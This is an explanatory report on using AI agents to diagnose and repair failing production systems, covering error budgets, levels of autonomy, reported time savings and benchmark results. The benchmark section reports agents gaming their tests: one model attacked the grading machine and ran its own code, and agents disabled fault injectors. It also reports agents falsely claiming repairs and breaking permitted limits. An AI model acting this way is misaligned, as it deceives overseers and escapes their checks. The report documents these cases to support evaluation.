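# AI agents in infrastructure operations: weighing faster repair against reliability and human control

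## What operations agents do and what is being traded

An operations agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, with tools for reading and changing live computer systems. Organisations use these agents to investigate failures in the systems that run their services and to propose or make fixes. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work, with some help from scripts. An agent can shorten an outage, but it can also break things that customers depend on, and engineers who rarely handle failures themselves may get worse at it.

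Companies call this work infrastructure and operations (I&O). Google calls its version, now more than two decades old, site reliability engineering (SRE). One reason to bring in agents is the volume of software changes. In *AI in SRE*, an account of Google's own practice, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues expect AI coding assistants to multiply the number of changes, with some organisations aiming for a fourfold gain in productivity. People cannot review changes at that rate. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* describes operations teams already struggling with defects in AI-written code.

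### One incident, from alert to recovery

In an invented online shop, a program called the checkout service charges the customer's card and records the order. Customers use the copy that runs in production, meaning the live systems that real users depend on, while engineers have separate test copies they can break freely. Customers attempt about 100 checkouts a minute.

The shop's reliability target is for 99.9% of checkout attempts to succeed over 30 days. Customers make 4.32 million attempts in that period, so 4,320 can fail before the shop misses its target. Engineers call this allowance the error budget. It exists because every software change carries some risk, and a team allowed no failures could never release anything.

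At 14:00 a new version of the checkout service goes live with a bug that makes orders paid with a saved card fail. These are 30 in every 100 orders. This is an incident, an unplanned failure of a live service that needs a response, though nobody at the shop knows about it yet. At 30 failures a minute, the whole month's error budget will last 144 minutes.

Engineers observe the system through its telemetry. Metrics are numbers over time, such as the share of checkouts that fail each minute. Logs are records of single events, such as the error message from one rejected order. A trace follows one request through all the services it touches. At 14:05 the failure metric crosses a threshold and an alert reaches the engineer on call, who is responsible that week for responding at any hour. Such alerts are imperfect. Teams mostly write them after a failure, to catch the same failure next time, and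 Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that a feature launch or an ordinary shift in traffic can look like a fault. So the engineer first has to establish whether anything is wrong.

The engineer then investigates. The logs show that every failed order used a saved card. The traces end inside the checkout service, which rules out the payment company, and the list of recent changes includes a release from five minutes before the alert. By 14:35 the engineer is fairly sure that the release caused the failures. The engineer can either restore the previous version (a rollback) or write a fix for the new one, and chooses the rollback because it is quicker. The engineer starts it at 14:38 and watches the failure metric until it returns to normal at 14:48.

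The rollback is a mitigation because it stops the harm to customers but leaves the bug in the new version. The repair comes the next day, when a developer removes the bug and releases the checkout service again. Remediation covers both. Time to mitigate runs from the start of the incident, not from the alert, so here it is 48 minutes, more than half of which was spent finding out what was wrong. The shop lost 1,440 checkouts, which used up a third of its error budget for the month.

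An operations agent goes through the same stages. Google's AI Operator, as Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe it, receives an alert, runs several investigations in parallel, forms and tests hypotheses about the cause, and selects a mitigation. After the change, it waits for a set period and stops if the alert clears. If the incident continues, it investigates again and looks for a different mitigation. When it cannot find the cause, or the case falls outside its permitted limits, it passes the incident to an engineer along with its investigation history.

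Google also runs a read-only tool, AI Alert, which has about two minutes to collect related anomalies, recent releases and similar past incidents and attach them to the alert. In the shop's case that alone might have been enough, since the 14:00 release would have been near the top of the list.

### Scripts and agents

Automation in operations is much older than language models. A team that has met the same failure several times writes a runbook, a procedure for that kind of incident, and often turns it into a script. The shop might have had a script that restored the previous version if checkout failures exceeded 5% within half an hour of a release. That afternoon, it would have worked better than either the engineer or any agent, because it needs no investigation and costs almost nothing to run. Engineers can also read it beforehand and tell exactly what it will do.

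Now suppose that the release is sound, but a security certificate for the connection to the payment company happens to expire at 14:03. Failures exceed 5% just after a release, so the script restores the old version. The failures continue because the script's fixed steps do not include checking certificates. An agent chooses each step based on the result of the previous one. It might query the logs, find messages about an expired certificate, notice that the failures began three minutes after the release, and propose renewing the certificate, even though nobody wrote a procedure for this combination of events.

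The same freedom makes an agent's behaviour hard to predict. Two runs on the same incident may take different routes, and an engineer cannot tell from the agent's instructions which change it will make. Mukhyala, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, writes in *Why most agentic AI strategies fail in I&O* that scripts are deterministic while agents' reasoning is not, and that a local error by an agent can affect an entire infrastructure within seconds. Scripts can also do damage quickly, but their mistakes come from a short list that someone could have checked in advance. Mukhyala adds that an agent without an accurate map of how systems connect will act on false assumptions, and few organisations of any size have a complete one.

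This suggests a rough division of labour between agents and scripts. Gartner (2025) advised managers to start using agents in narrow domains where a task takes some complex judgment and has no predefined outcome. Where the outcome is predefined, a script is usually enough. An agent can also diagnose a problem and then call a tested rollback script to make the change. Google's design goes further by having separate software check and carry out whatever AI Operator requests.

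### Speed, reliability and control

Giving an agent this work means weighing speed, reliability and control. Speed is the easiest to quantify and is measured as time to mitigate. Reliability is whether the agent's change works and whether it harms anything else. Control is whether people can understand what the agent is doing and why, stop it, and do the work themselves if they have to switch it off.

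Faster repair often improves reliability. Suppose an agent finds the faulty release within four minutes of the alert, an engineer takes five minutes to approve the rollback, and the rollback takes its usual ten. Customers can pay again at 14:24. The shop has lost 720 checkouts instead of 1,440, and its reliability figure for the month is better because the mitigation was fast. A slow, careful response that reaches the same answer only uses up more of the error budget.

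The conflict starts when the agent's answer may be wrong. Suppose the agent mistakes the failures for a sign of overload and adds checkout servers, all running the faulty version. The failures continue, and the extra servers open so many connections to the shop's database that the product pages, which share it, stop loading. Customers who could still browse at 14:05 see error messages by 14:12. Engineers use the term blast radius for how much of a system, and how many users, a wrong action can harm, and here it covers the whole shop.

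Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a harmful change. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when dozens of changes go out in quick succession, rolling back to an old version may also remove a security patch that arrived in between. The checkout metric would still look healthy without the patch.

An engineer who has to approve the change might catch either mistake. In the example, when the agent is right, that check delays the repair by five minutes, during which 150 more checkouts fail. Whether the check is worth the delay depends on how often the agent is wrong, how bad its errors are, and how many of them a hurried engineer would notice.

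Human control can also improve repair speed and reliability. An engineer who can follow an agent's reasoning can take over partway through a repair without starting again, and one who can halt a bad change can limit the damage. A loss of control is harder to notice than a loss of speed or reliability, because nobody gets an alert when a team forgets how to run a system by hand. Nathan Hill, who leads research at Gartner, told managers in IT-Online's *Weak AI governance will lead to business-critical service disruptions* (2026) that the more an organisation depends on its agents, the less freedom it has to switch them off.

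### Google's levels of autonomy

Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels of agent autonomy, L0 to L4, by who performs each part of the response. The table below follows their written definitions, in which people do everything at L0. Their summary grid instead assigns monitoring at L0 to automation, and it labels the approval step "Mitigate".

| Level | Monitor | Investigate | Approve the change | Make the change | Direct a response of several steps |
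|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Automation | Automation | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial autonomy | Automation | Automation | Person | Automation | Person |
| L3, high autonomy | Automation | Automation | Automation, for well-defined cases | Automation, for well-defined cases | Person |
| L4, full autonomy | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation |

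At L1 the shop's engineer receives a message that the 14:00 release is the likely cause, then runs the rollback by hand. Google credits its L1 hypothesis tool with a 10% cut in mean time to mitigate. At L2 the agent prepares the rollback and the engineer accepts or rejects it. At L3 the agent rolls back by itself, because the team has defined in advance the case of a failed release with a known good predecessor, and the engineer may get a notification. If the rollback fails, an L4 agent could try another fix, reverse any step that made matters worse, and keep working until the service is stable.

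Most of the risk comes with the move from L2 to L3, when the agent starts making changes without waiting for a person. The levels describe permissions for particular kinds of action, so one agent can hold several at once. AI Operator, for example, works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. The boundary between L3 and L4 is less clear than it looks in the table, because AI Operator already investigates again and devises a new mitigation when its first one fails, which is part of the definition of L4. An organisation that adopts the scheme would do better to list the permitted actions than to rely on the label.

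### How common operations agents are

A Gartner forecast from 4 December 2025 appears in both vendors' marketing and the press. In *Predicts 2026*, Haight, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) put the share of enterprises using AI agents to operate their IT infrastructure at under 5% in 2025 and expected it to reach 70% by 2029. Gartner repeats the 70% figure on its website, in *AI for I&O*. Both numbers also appear in @IT's *エージェント型AIでITインフラ運用は転換期に 担当部署の役割は大きく変化*, a Japanese translation of a March 2026 Gartner article, which describes the operation as semi-autonomous. This is very different from predicting that 70% of enterprises will let agents run their infrastructure unsupervised.

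Gartner seems to have lowered its forecast since. Mreža's *AI će preuzeti četvrtinu poslova u IT infrastrukturi i operacijama*, a Croatian account of a 2026 Gartner report on AI in IT operations, puts the share of enterprises that will deploy agents as part of infrastructure operations at 60% by 2029, up from under 10% now. This wording differs slightly from that of the earlier forecast but is, if anything, looser, so the reduction looks real. Gartner also expects human approval to become much less common, falling from 80% of the actions AI proposed in 2025 to 20% in 2029, as fixed rules about what an agent may do replace case-by-case consent.

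Gartner estimates that nearly 0% of organisations now use agents that work with minimal human involvement and predicts that 50% will by 2030, according to IT-Online's *Top AI trends in infrastructure and operations in 2027* (2026). These figures all come from one firm, which sells advice to the managers who would have to act on them.

Surveys of current use give higher numbers, mainly because their questions are easier to answer yes to. TechTarget reports two from May 2026. In the first, by the research firm Omdia, 81% of 400 IT and security professionals in North America named IT operations as an area where they were using, piloting or planning to use agents, so the figure combines plans with actual use. In the second, theCUBE Research asked 330 IT professionals how they used AI in decisions about their networks. For 60%, AI made recommendations and a person then triggered the automation,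 which is close to L2. Another 28.5% reported autonomous actions, up from about 20% in earlier rounds. That result is compatible with Gartner's "nearly 0%", because a company can let software reroute network traffic on its own and still have engineers handle almost everything else.

Products are moving ahead of this practice. In December 2026, NeuBird AI introduced an agent that takes the role of incident commander, the person who coordinates a response, and calls people in when it needs their judgment (Stevens, 2026, *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reporting from the launch).

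Safeguards lag behind the use of agents. Gartner surveyed 298 infrastructure leaders in the US and UK in June and July 2026, and 95% of their organisations had had at least one agent-related incident in the previous 12 months, IT-Online reports. This figure does not distinguish minor slips from serious outages. Only 15% of the organisations had automatic circuit breakers, which halt an agent when its errors start to escalate. Although 57% of the leaders called their own governance weak, 70% believed their agents were operating within safe boundaries, so at least a quarter held both views.

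## Estimating what faster remediation is worth

An agent shortens an outage only in the stages where it replaces human work or runs alongside it, so estimating its value starts with how long each stage takes. Incident researchers usually count four stages, as in *CloudIR-Bench* (2026): detection, triage (judging how serious the failure is and finding the right team), diagnosis and mitigation. The example below splits mitigation into deciding on a change, making it, and waiting for the service to recover. The times are invented, and the service is completely down throughout.

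| Stage | No agent | Read-only agent | Agent that acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the failure | 5 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Reach an engineer | 10 min | 10 min | none |
| Diagnose | 30 min | 5 min, during the wait for the engineer | 5 min |
| Decide on a change | 5 min | 5 min | none |
| Make the change | 2 min | 2 min | 2 min |
| Recover | 8 min | 8 min | 8 min |
| Total | 60 min | 30 min | 20 min |

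Without an agent, diagnosis takes up half of the outage. The read-only agent, which cannot change anything, halves the outage by starting work at the alert and finishing its diagnosis before the engineer has opened a laptop. Letting the agent act alone saves another 10 minutes. Three quarters of the possible time savings are therefore available without removing the approval gate, where a person accepts or rejects a proposed change.

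The gate costs 10 minutes because the agent's answer waits five minutes for the engineer to arrive and another five for a decision. In general:

cost of the gate = time to decide + any time by which reaching the engineer exceeds the agent's diagnosis

If engineers are already at their desks and respond within two minutes, the gate adds only five minutes. If waking someone at night takes half an hour, the gate adds 30 minutes. The call may also go to the wrong team, and each transfer adds another wait. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), about 9% of the incidents detected by monitoring and 14.3% of those reported by people went to the wrong team first or needed several teams.

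### Minutes and the reliability target

A target of 99.9% availability allows 43.2 minutes of complete failure in 30 days. The 60-minute outage exceeds that error budget by 16.8 minutes, while the 30-minute outage leaves 13.2 minutes and the 20-minute outage leaves 23.2. A team that expects one such outage a month can meet its target with a read-only agent and keep the gate. With two a month, outages handled with the read-only agent total 60 minutes and the team misses its target. With an agent acting alone, they would total 40 minutes, and the team would just meet its target if the agent never made an outage worse.

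Partial failures use up the budget more slowly. In the checkout incident described earlier, 30% of orders failed, so a 10-minute wait at the gate would have used as much of the budget as three minutes of complete failure.

The gate adds little to the length of very long incidents. *TSGuard* (2025) reports a median time to mitigate of 52.5 hours for a year of production incidents at Microsoft Azure, and 10 minutes is about 0.3% of that. An agent that finds the cause in five minutes may not help much either if most of the work is writing and releasing a fix. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of incidents in services that run AI models, links long times to mitigate to periods when engineers relied on hotfixes, which are code they had to write and release urgently. In May 2025, a quarter of the incidents it studied took more than about 49 hours, up from 32 hours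 in April.

### Reported time savings

Google has the best-designed measurement of a real time saving. It credits its hypothesis tool with a 10% cut in mean time to mitigate, based on an A/B test in which Papapanagiotou and colleagues compared incidents with and without the tool. Both groups come from the same period, so a change in staffing or software should affect them about equally. Google does not give the number of incidents or a margin of error.

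This is much less than the 50% in the example. One reason may be that the tool starts only after someone has declared an incident, so it may not shorten the wait for an engineer. Wrong suggestions are probably another. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's diagnostic agent found the exact root cause in 45% of the cases they scored. Suppose that a correct diagnosis leads to the 30-minute outage in the example, while a wrong one wastes 10 minutes of the engineer's time before a normal investigation, so the outage lasts 70 minutes. At 45% accuracy the average outage lasts 52 minutes, a cut of only 13%. If the agent were right less than a quarter of the time, it would make outages longer on average.

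Google reports a larger cut, about 44%, from its Investigation Dashboards, which collect the evidence about an incident on one page and run automated checks. Product teams have written more than a hundred of these checks. The figure covers "supported incidents", and Google does not explain what it compared them with. Teams probably wrote checks for the failures they understood best, which engineers may already have been fixing faster than other failures. Engineers can also launch a fix from the dashboard, so some of the saving may come from quicker action rather than quicker diagnosis. Google gives no figure for the time saved by AI Operator, the agent that makes changes itself, although the agent has run on thousands of incidents.

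Meta's Diviner advises engineers, who make every change themselves. Where service experts had written diagnostic procedures for it, incidents with Diviner took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation (95% confidence interval 45.7% to 57.9%). Without such procedures, the reduction was between zero and 10%. This gap suggests much of the benefit comes from the experts' written knowledge, which someone has to produce and keep up to date. Meta did not assign Diviner to incidents at random, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that differences in incident type, staffing or telemetry may account for part of the result.

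Diviner is also slower than the agent in the example. It takes a median of seven minutes to produce a first useful lead and about 15 to reach a final conclusion. With a 15-minute diagnosis, the example outage lasts 35 minutes with the gate and 30 without it. The gate now adds only five minutes because the engineer arrives before the agent has finished. Meta recently began running Diviner on weaker signals, before a failure is serious enough to open an incident, and its output then arrived about half an hour sooner at the median. Ghosh and colleagues measured only when the output was available, so this does not show that engineers ended those outages sooner.

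Snowflake, a cloud data company, uses an agent to fix failures in its own data pipelines, the programs that move and transform data. According to Snowflake's *The Path to Autonomous Data Engineering* (2026), after detecting a failure, the agent takes under 16 minutes on average to open a pull request, a proposed code change for a person to review. This self-reported average excludes review, release and recovery, so the full repair takes longer, especially if the pull request waits overnight for review. Snowflake gives no comparable time for its engineers. It says its team has merged hundreds of the agent's pull requests but doesn't say how many they rejected.

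*Bian Que* (2026), which describes an agent system for running online services, reports that mean time to resolution fell by more than 50%. The paper compares one month before the rollout with the six months after it and has no control group. The rollout also stopped unstable releases and suppressed false alerts, so the incidents engineers faced afterwards differed from those before.

All these figures come from the organisations that built or ran the tools. No outside group seems to have measured how much operations agents shorten live outages. In *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, Alenezi (2026) looked for evidence on AI in software delivery more broadly and found only one published quasi-experiment that included recovery time. It covered 42 changes by one team, whose recovery time fell from 4.2 hours to 2.8. In Alenezi's own simulation, agents cut recovery time by 29% to 38%, but that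 result follows from assumptions about what agents can do.

### How average repair times mislead

A company can make an agent look very fast by counting only the incidents it solved. In a hypothetical case, a team has 60 easy incidents that take engineers 20 minutes each and 40 hard ones that take three hours each, for an average of 84 minutes. An agent then solves each easy one in five minutes, but fails on the hard ones and delays each by 10 minutes before handing it to engineers. The team could announce that incidents the agent solved took 94% less time than its old average. Across all 100 incidents, the average fell from 84 minutes to 79, or 6%.

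Malik (2026) reports in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* that an agent for Microsoft Azure's network cut resolution time from hours to minutes. This figure covers only incidents in well-understood categories that the agent handled without a person. Malik gives no average that includes the incidents the agent passed to engineers, so the effect on the network as a whole could be large or small.

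A few very long incidents can also dominate an average. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, describe an assistant that a team at Amazon Web Services used on 232 tickets over 17 weeks. The assistant posted its first comment after a median of 36 seconds. They conclude that it helped the team resolve incidents faster, but their tables do not support this. For tickets that monitoring opened automatically, the weekly average open time ranged from 0.67 to 12.91 days, and one week accounts for half of the total open time in the first eight. The average was 4.2 days over those eight weeks and 4.7 days over the next nine. The study also has no figures from before the team began using the assistant.

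The assistant may still have been useful, since a half-hour saving on diagnosis is hard to detect in the total time of a ticket that stays open for four days. D'Antonio and Xie say they wanted to measure time to diagnosis, but their ticketing system did not track it.

Incident durations are hard to summarize with an average because most incidents are short and a few are extremely long. *Measuring Incident Duration*, a statistical analysis, models a typical company with a median duration of 70 minutes, where one incident in 20 lasts more than nine hours. Those long incidents raise the mean to about 153 minutes, more than twice the median.

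*Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič's 2021 report for Google, used simulations to test whether teams would notice a real improvement. Blameless quotes the results for three companies in *what are mttx metrics good for*. Every simulated improvement worked, yet mean time to repair appeared to get worse in 38%, 40% and 20% of the runs, so a manager relying on that average would have rejected a useful tool in those runs.

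*Measuring Incident Duration* repeats the exercise with a statistical test better suited to such lopsided data. With 100 incidents before a change and 100 after, roughly two years' worth, the test detects a real 10% cut only about 8% of the time. Detecting it reliably takes around 4,000 incidents in each group, or 80 years of data at the same rate. But with 100 incidents in each group, the test detects a 50% cut about 97% of the time.

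Most organisations therefore could not confirm Google's 10% figure from their own incidents, but they could find out within two years whether an agent halves their outage time. Timing diagnosis separately should give an answer sooner, because agents shorten that stage most.

Average duration also doesn't reflect how many incidents occur. If better testing prevents short outages, the team's average rises even though customers lose less time, while an agent that opens and closes trivial incidents lowers it. De Vesine and Luck, in *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, warn that both average recovery time and raw incident counts create perverse incentives. The total error budget consumed by incidents, including those the agent gave up on, is harder to distort and closer to what customers experience.

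### Whether people can keep up

Much of the case for letting agents act alone is that operations work is growing faster than operations teams can. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that Google must let agents change production if it is to hold operating costs steady while development speeds up fourfold, a figure that is both a projection and a target. Malik makes a similar argument about networks, where incidents increase at least as fast as the infrastructure but the engineering staff cannot. Snowflake reports that its failures rose because it had more pipelines, not because the pipelines got worse, and that its team did not keep pace.

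The argument holds only if the extra code reaches production, where it can cause incidents, and so far much of it has not. CircleCI (2026), whose service builds and tests code, found that activity on its platform grew 59% on average in a year but only 4% for the median team. Thoughtworks, which sponsored the research, adds that the median team did 15% more work on separate branches, where developers prepare changes, and 7% less on the main branch, from which teams normally release. CircleCI's newsletter reported that by August 2026 teams were fixing broken main branches faster, but most were still not delivering software any faster (Confident Commit (2026), in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*). Google may be heading for a fourfold rise in released changes, but such growth is not yet typical.

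The share of changes that cause failures also matters, and the evidence on it is more worrying. Google Cloud's (2025) annual research on software delivery found that AI adoption is associated with less stable delivery, which the company attributes to rising change volume where testing and feedback are weak. The software-analytics company Faros AI reports in *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* that incidents per merged pull request have more than tripled, based on data from 22,000 developers. If that applied everywhere, a fourfold rise in changes would bring nearly 14 times as many incidents. However, this is one vendor's figure, and the increase may partly reflect how its customers record incidents.

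A series of outages in November 2026 offers some support for the volume argument. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the outages to companies patching security flaws on a much larger scale after AI models found thousands of them. The individual causes fit this explanation only loosely. Microsoft traced nearly a day of lost email service to two bugs, one of which went unnoticed for three months. At the Federal Aviation Administration, a router problem led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations.

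Suppose incidents do quadruple. In the example, an engineer without an agent spends 45 minutes on each one, from diagnosis to recovery. A read-only agent cuts this to 15 minutes, so four incidents take an hour of the engineer's time, a third more than one incident used to take. On these numbers, a team could handle most of the increase and still approve every change. Meta's results are less encouraging. Diviner was associated with a fall of only about 15% in engineers' effort before mitigation, though elapsed time fell much more. At that rate, four times the incidents would mean 3.4 times the work, and teams would face real pressure to let agents handle routine cases alone.

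Malik also argues that network failures can spread within seconds, while people take minutes or hours to respond. Agents that need several minutes to diagnose a fault are also too slow to stop the spread. Only an automatic response that engineers prepared in advance can act in time.

The error budget sets a stricter limit than staffing. If the example service has four complete outages in 30 days instead of one, and an agent acting alone ends each in 20 minutes, the service is down for 80 minutes, almost double the 43.2 that a 99.9% target allows. Meeting the target would mean ending each outage within 10.8 minutes, but detection, the change itself and recovery take 15, so even instant diagnosis would not be enough. Whether a person or an agent does the repairs, a service with that many outages needs fewer or smaller failures, through better testing before release or by releasing each change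 to a few users first.

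## Testing whether the agent repairs systems correctly

To measure how often agents repair systems correctly, researchers deliberately break a running copy of a system and let an agent try to fix it. Their 2026 results look contradictory. *SREGym* (Clark, Su et al., 2026) reports that the best agent mitigated 78.5% of failures. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla et al., 2026), which used newer models, reports a best success rate of 64.3%. In *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai et al., 2026), nothing tested repaired more than 2.4% of faults in time.

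Two other tests are narrower. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2Act, which checks whether a model chooses a valid repair after seeing the evidence from an incident. DBA-Bench, whose results Fu and colleagues quote, covers database faults and includes human experts for comparison.

| Test | What the agent faces | What counts as success | Best automated result |
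|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym | 90 problems, mostly with one fault, and 30 minutes for each | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | 78.5% |
| Incident-Arena | 20 tasks, 12 of them with several faults, and an hour for each | The service recovers, the repair lasts, and the agent has changed nothing it shouldn't | 64.3% |
| SRE-Marathon | About 60 overlapping faults in an hour, each lasting 4 to 12 minutes | The agent's own action ends the fault before it expires | 2.4% |
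| R2Act | Recorded evidence from 302 incidents | The chosen action is on a list of valid ones | 60.3% |
| DBA-Bench | 106 database faults | The database recovers and the agent breaks no safety rule | 17.9% |

The agents differ from test to test, but most of the spread comes from what the tests ask and how they check the answer.

### What counts as a repair

Suppose the shop's checkout service has a memory leak that makes it stop working every few hours. If an agent restarts the service, the alert clears and customers can pay again, but only until the memory next fills up. Some tests would count this as a success. Clark and colleagues point out that a script that only restarts services can "solve" 8 of the 18 mitigation problems in ITBench, an older test that checks only whether the alert has cleared. SREGym's checking programs also verify that the agent has dealt with the fault and that user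 requests succeed.

Incident-Arena is stricter still, requiring a repair to pass two gates. After the agent finishes, the outcome gate sends fresh traffic through the system for three minutes and measures how many requests succeed and how quickly. The researchers set the limits beforehand by measuring a healthy copy of the system. The safety gate checks whether the repair lasts and whether it did any damage. It restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, then confirms that the agent's setting is still in place. An agent also fails this gate if it changed something outside the task's permitted list or harmed protected data. This rules out shortcuts such as emptying an overloaded queue, which makes the system look healthy but discards customers' requests.

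The safety gate changes the result a great deal. According to the table of verdicts that Fu and colleagues give, 71% of their 3,000 trials passed the outcome gate, but only 38% passed both. A test that looked only at whether the service had recovered would have made the agents seem almost twice as good. (The paper's figures do not all agree. It gives the best score as 60%, 64.3% or 65% in different places and counts either 1,861 or 1,948 failed trials, so its percentages are best read as approximate.)

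An agent's own report is a poor substitute for such checks. Fu and colleagues modified one task so that a hidden process put the fault back about once a second, making a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, it had relied on one real test write that happened to succeed before the fault came back. On the normal version of the task, all 17 reports were correct. The outcome gate rejected all 11 false reports because it kept measuring for longer.

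Researchers also have to keep the agent from tampering with the test. In an early version of Incident-Arena, the instructions left out what the agent had to submit, and Claude Opus 5 responded by attacking the grading machine and running its own code on it. In two older tests, an agent could find the programs that inject the faults and turn them off. Clark and colleagues' SREGym hides these programs from the agent.

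Scoring rules can lower scores as well as raise them. In a test of diagnosis alone, Artificial Analysis (2026) deducts marks when a model names other causes besides the true one. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took an average of 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 turns and scored about 46%. The penalty makes more sense for an agent that acts on its own diagnosis, since each extra cause it names could lead to an unnecessary change, than for one that reports to an engineer, who might not mind a short list of possible causes.

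### Background noise and unfamiliar failures

A large live system always has minor faults, such as a program crashing and restarting itself or a few requests timing out, that are unrelated to the outage an engineer is trying to fix. Clark and colleagues imitated this by adding two minor disturbances every five minutes, each lasting two minutes. They tested two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and a specialised operations agent called Stratus, which they ran with two different models.

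| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, quiet system | Correct diagnosis, with noise | Mitigation, quiet system | Mitigation, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 40.4% | 41.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 63.7% | 61.9% |

Noise lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 10 points for three of the four combinations. The agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly they found, which was sometimes one of the harmless disturbances. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real cause but ignored it because it did not fit its existing theory.

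Mitigation scores fell less, except for Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which dropped 17 points. That combination had produced the headline score of 78.5%, so a buyer comparing agents by their scores on quiet systems would have picked the one that noise affected most.

Agents had more trouble with unfamiliar failures. Of SREGym's 90 problems, 34 come from older tests, 43 resemble those, and 13 involve failures the older tests leave out, such as faulty hardware or several interacting faults. Clark and colleagues measured how often an agent both diagnosed and mitigated a failure in the same run. In a quiet system, this rate fell from 60.8% on the older problems to 28.2% on the new kinds of failure for Claude Code, from 57.8% to 15.4% for Codex, and from 63.7% to 17.9% for Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

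Claude Code's fall is less certain than it looks, because 28.2% is only 11 successes in 39 runs (three runs on each of 13 problems). When the researchers repeated these problems with background noise, which should make them harder, Claude Code succeeded 19 times. The other two agents stayed below 20% with and without noise. Claude Code's fall was entirely in diagnosis. Without noise, it mitigated 74.4% of the unfamiliar failures, slightly more than the 71.6% on the older problems.

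One of the unfamiliar problems is a failing disk that makes a database crash. Every agent blamed the application's error handling, and none suggested checking the disk. Another is a metastable failure, in which a system stays broken after the original trouble has passed. In SREGym's version, a brief slowdown makes requests time out, the software retries each one up to 30 times, and the retries keep the system too busy to recover. Similar problems combine a bad setting with a limit on memory or processing power that leaves too little spare capacity. Agents reliably found the bad setting but almost never the limit, because the limit produces no error message. No agent worked out how the two interacted.

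Results on unfamiliar failures should count for more than their share of the test, because scripts are least likely to cover these failures.

### Wrong diagnosis, working repair

Agents in SREGym often fixed failures they had misdiagnosed. They mitigated the failure in 22% to 62% of runs after a wrong diagnosis, depending on the agent and how noisy the system was, and in 68% to 89% after a correct one. For Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a quiet system, about three in ten successful mitigations followed a wrong diagnosis.

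Clark and colleagues describe two ways an agent can repair a system despite a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes it recognises a symptom and applies a standard remedy, such as a restart, that works whatever the cause. In other cases it sees that the failure persists, forms a new theory and tries again. Stratus averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

Persistence like this is useful, and engineers do the same when a service is down. But the test system has no customers, while in production each failed attempt is another change to a system that is already failing. SREGym's score does not subtract anything for failed attempts. Stratus can undo an attempt that did not help, and Clark and colleagues credit this feature for Stratus's high mitigation score. Without it, an agent that needs four attempts could leave three unwanted changes behind. A team that trusts the agent's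 account of the incident may also repair the wrong thing.

R2Act examines the opposite case, where the diagnosis is right but the repair is wrong. Qi and colleagues injected 302 faults into a demonstration online shop and recorded the logs, metrics and system state. Given this evidence, a model had to name the cause, then choose an operation and its target. The five main models could also look up relevant examples. These models named the faulty service 91.4% to 99.7% of the time, but only 36.8% to 60.3% of their repair plans were valid. Even when a model identified both the service and the type of fault correctly, 39.5% to 62.0% of its plans were invalid. The usual mistake was choosing the wrong operation. For example, if a fault stops the shopping-cart service from looking up the network addresses of other services, restarting the cart does not fix the lookup.

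These figures probably exaggerate how often a model would choose a useless repair. Address-lookup (DNS) faults make up 96 of the 302 incidents, and all five models failed on every one, producing 480 of the 755 invalid plans. Across the other 206 incidents, about 27% of plans were invalid, roughly half the overall rate. The failure of every model on every DNS fault suggests that the required answer format played some part, and Qi and colleagues note that plans for these faults often left out which connection to repair. A person reviewing the plan could fill that in, but software that carries out plans automatically could not.

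The researchers also ran one model's plans against the same faults in a live copy of the shop. All 146 valid plans restored the service. But they counted a recovery only if the plan was already on the valid list, so the test doesn't show whether some "invalid" plans would also have worked.

R2Act also compares the models with scripted repair. Qi and colleagues took the correct diagnosis for each incident and looked up the repair in a fixed table, with one action for each type of fault. This produced a valid plan 59.9% of the time. The best of the five models produced one 60.5% of the time when its own diagnosis was correct. So letting the model choose the repair added almost nothing on these incidents. This supports leaving the repair to a tested script, at least for faults a team knows well enough to put in a table.

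DBA-Bench is the only one of the five tests with a human score. According to Fu and colleagues, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of its 106 scenarios, while the best automated system did so for 17.9%. The automated systems included agents built on GPT-5.5, which is no longer among the strongest models, so the gap may have narrowed, but it has probably not closed. *DiagDBench* (2026), a newer test with 454 expert-annotated database problems, reports persistent limitations in the agents it covers.

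### Knowing when the repair is finished

An agent can take the correct actions and still fail the task. For each task in Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues have a reference solution, a small set of actions known to work. Agents usually took their first correct action within a few minutes (median 3.3). In 1,638 trials the agent took every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of those trials passed.

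The other 672 trials failed even though the whole fix was in place at some point. About half failed only the outcome gate. In some of these, the agent stopped while a restart was still under way or a backlog was still draining. More often, the agent did not clean up damage the fault had caused, such as duplicate or inconsistent records. In the shop, restoring the old version of the checkout service would not refund customers whom the faulty version had charged twice.

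Most of the rest failed the safety gate, often because the agent undermined its own repairs. In 145 trials, it rescheduled a maintenance job to a time that still caused problems. In 38, it set the number of database connections correctly but later raised it past the safe limit.

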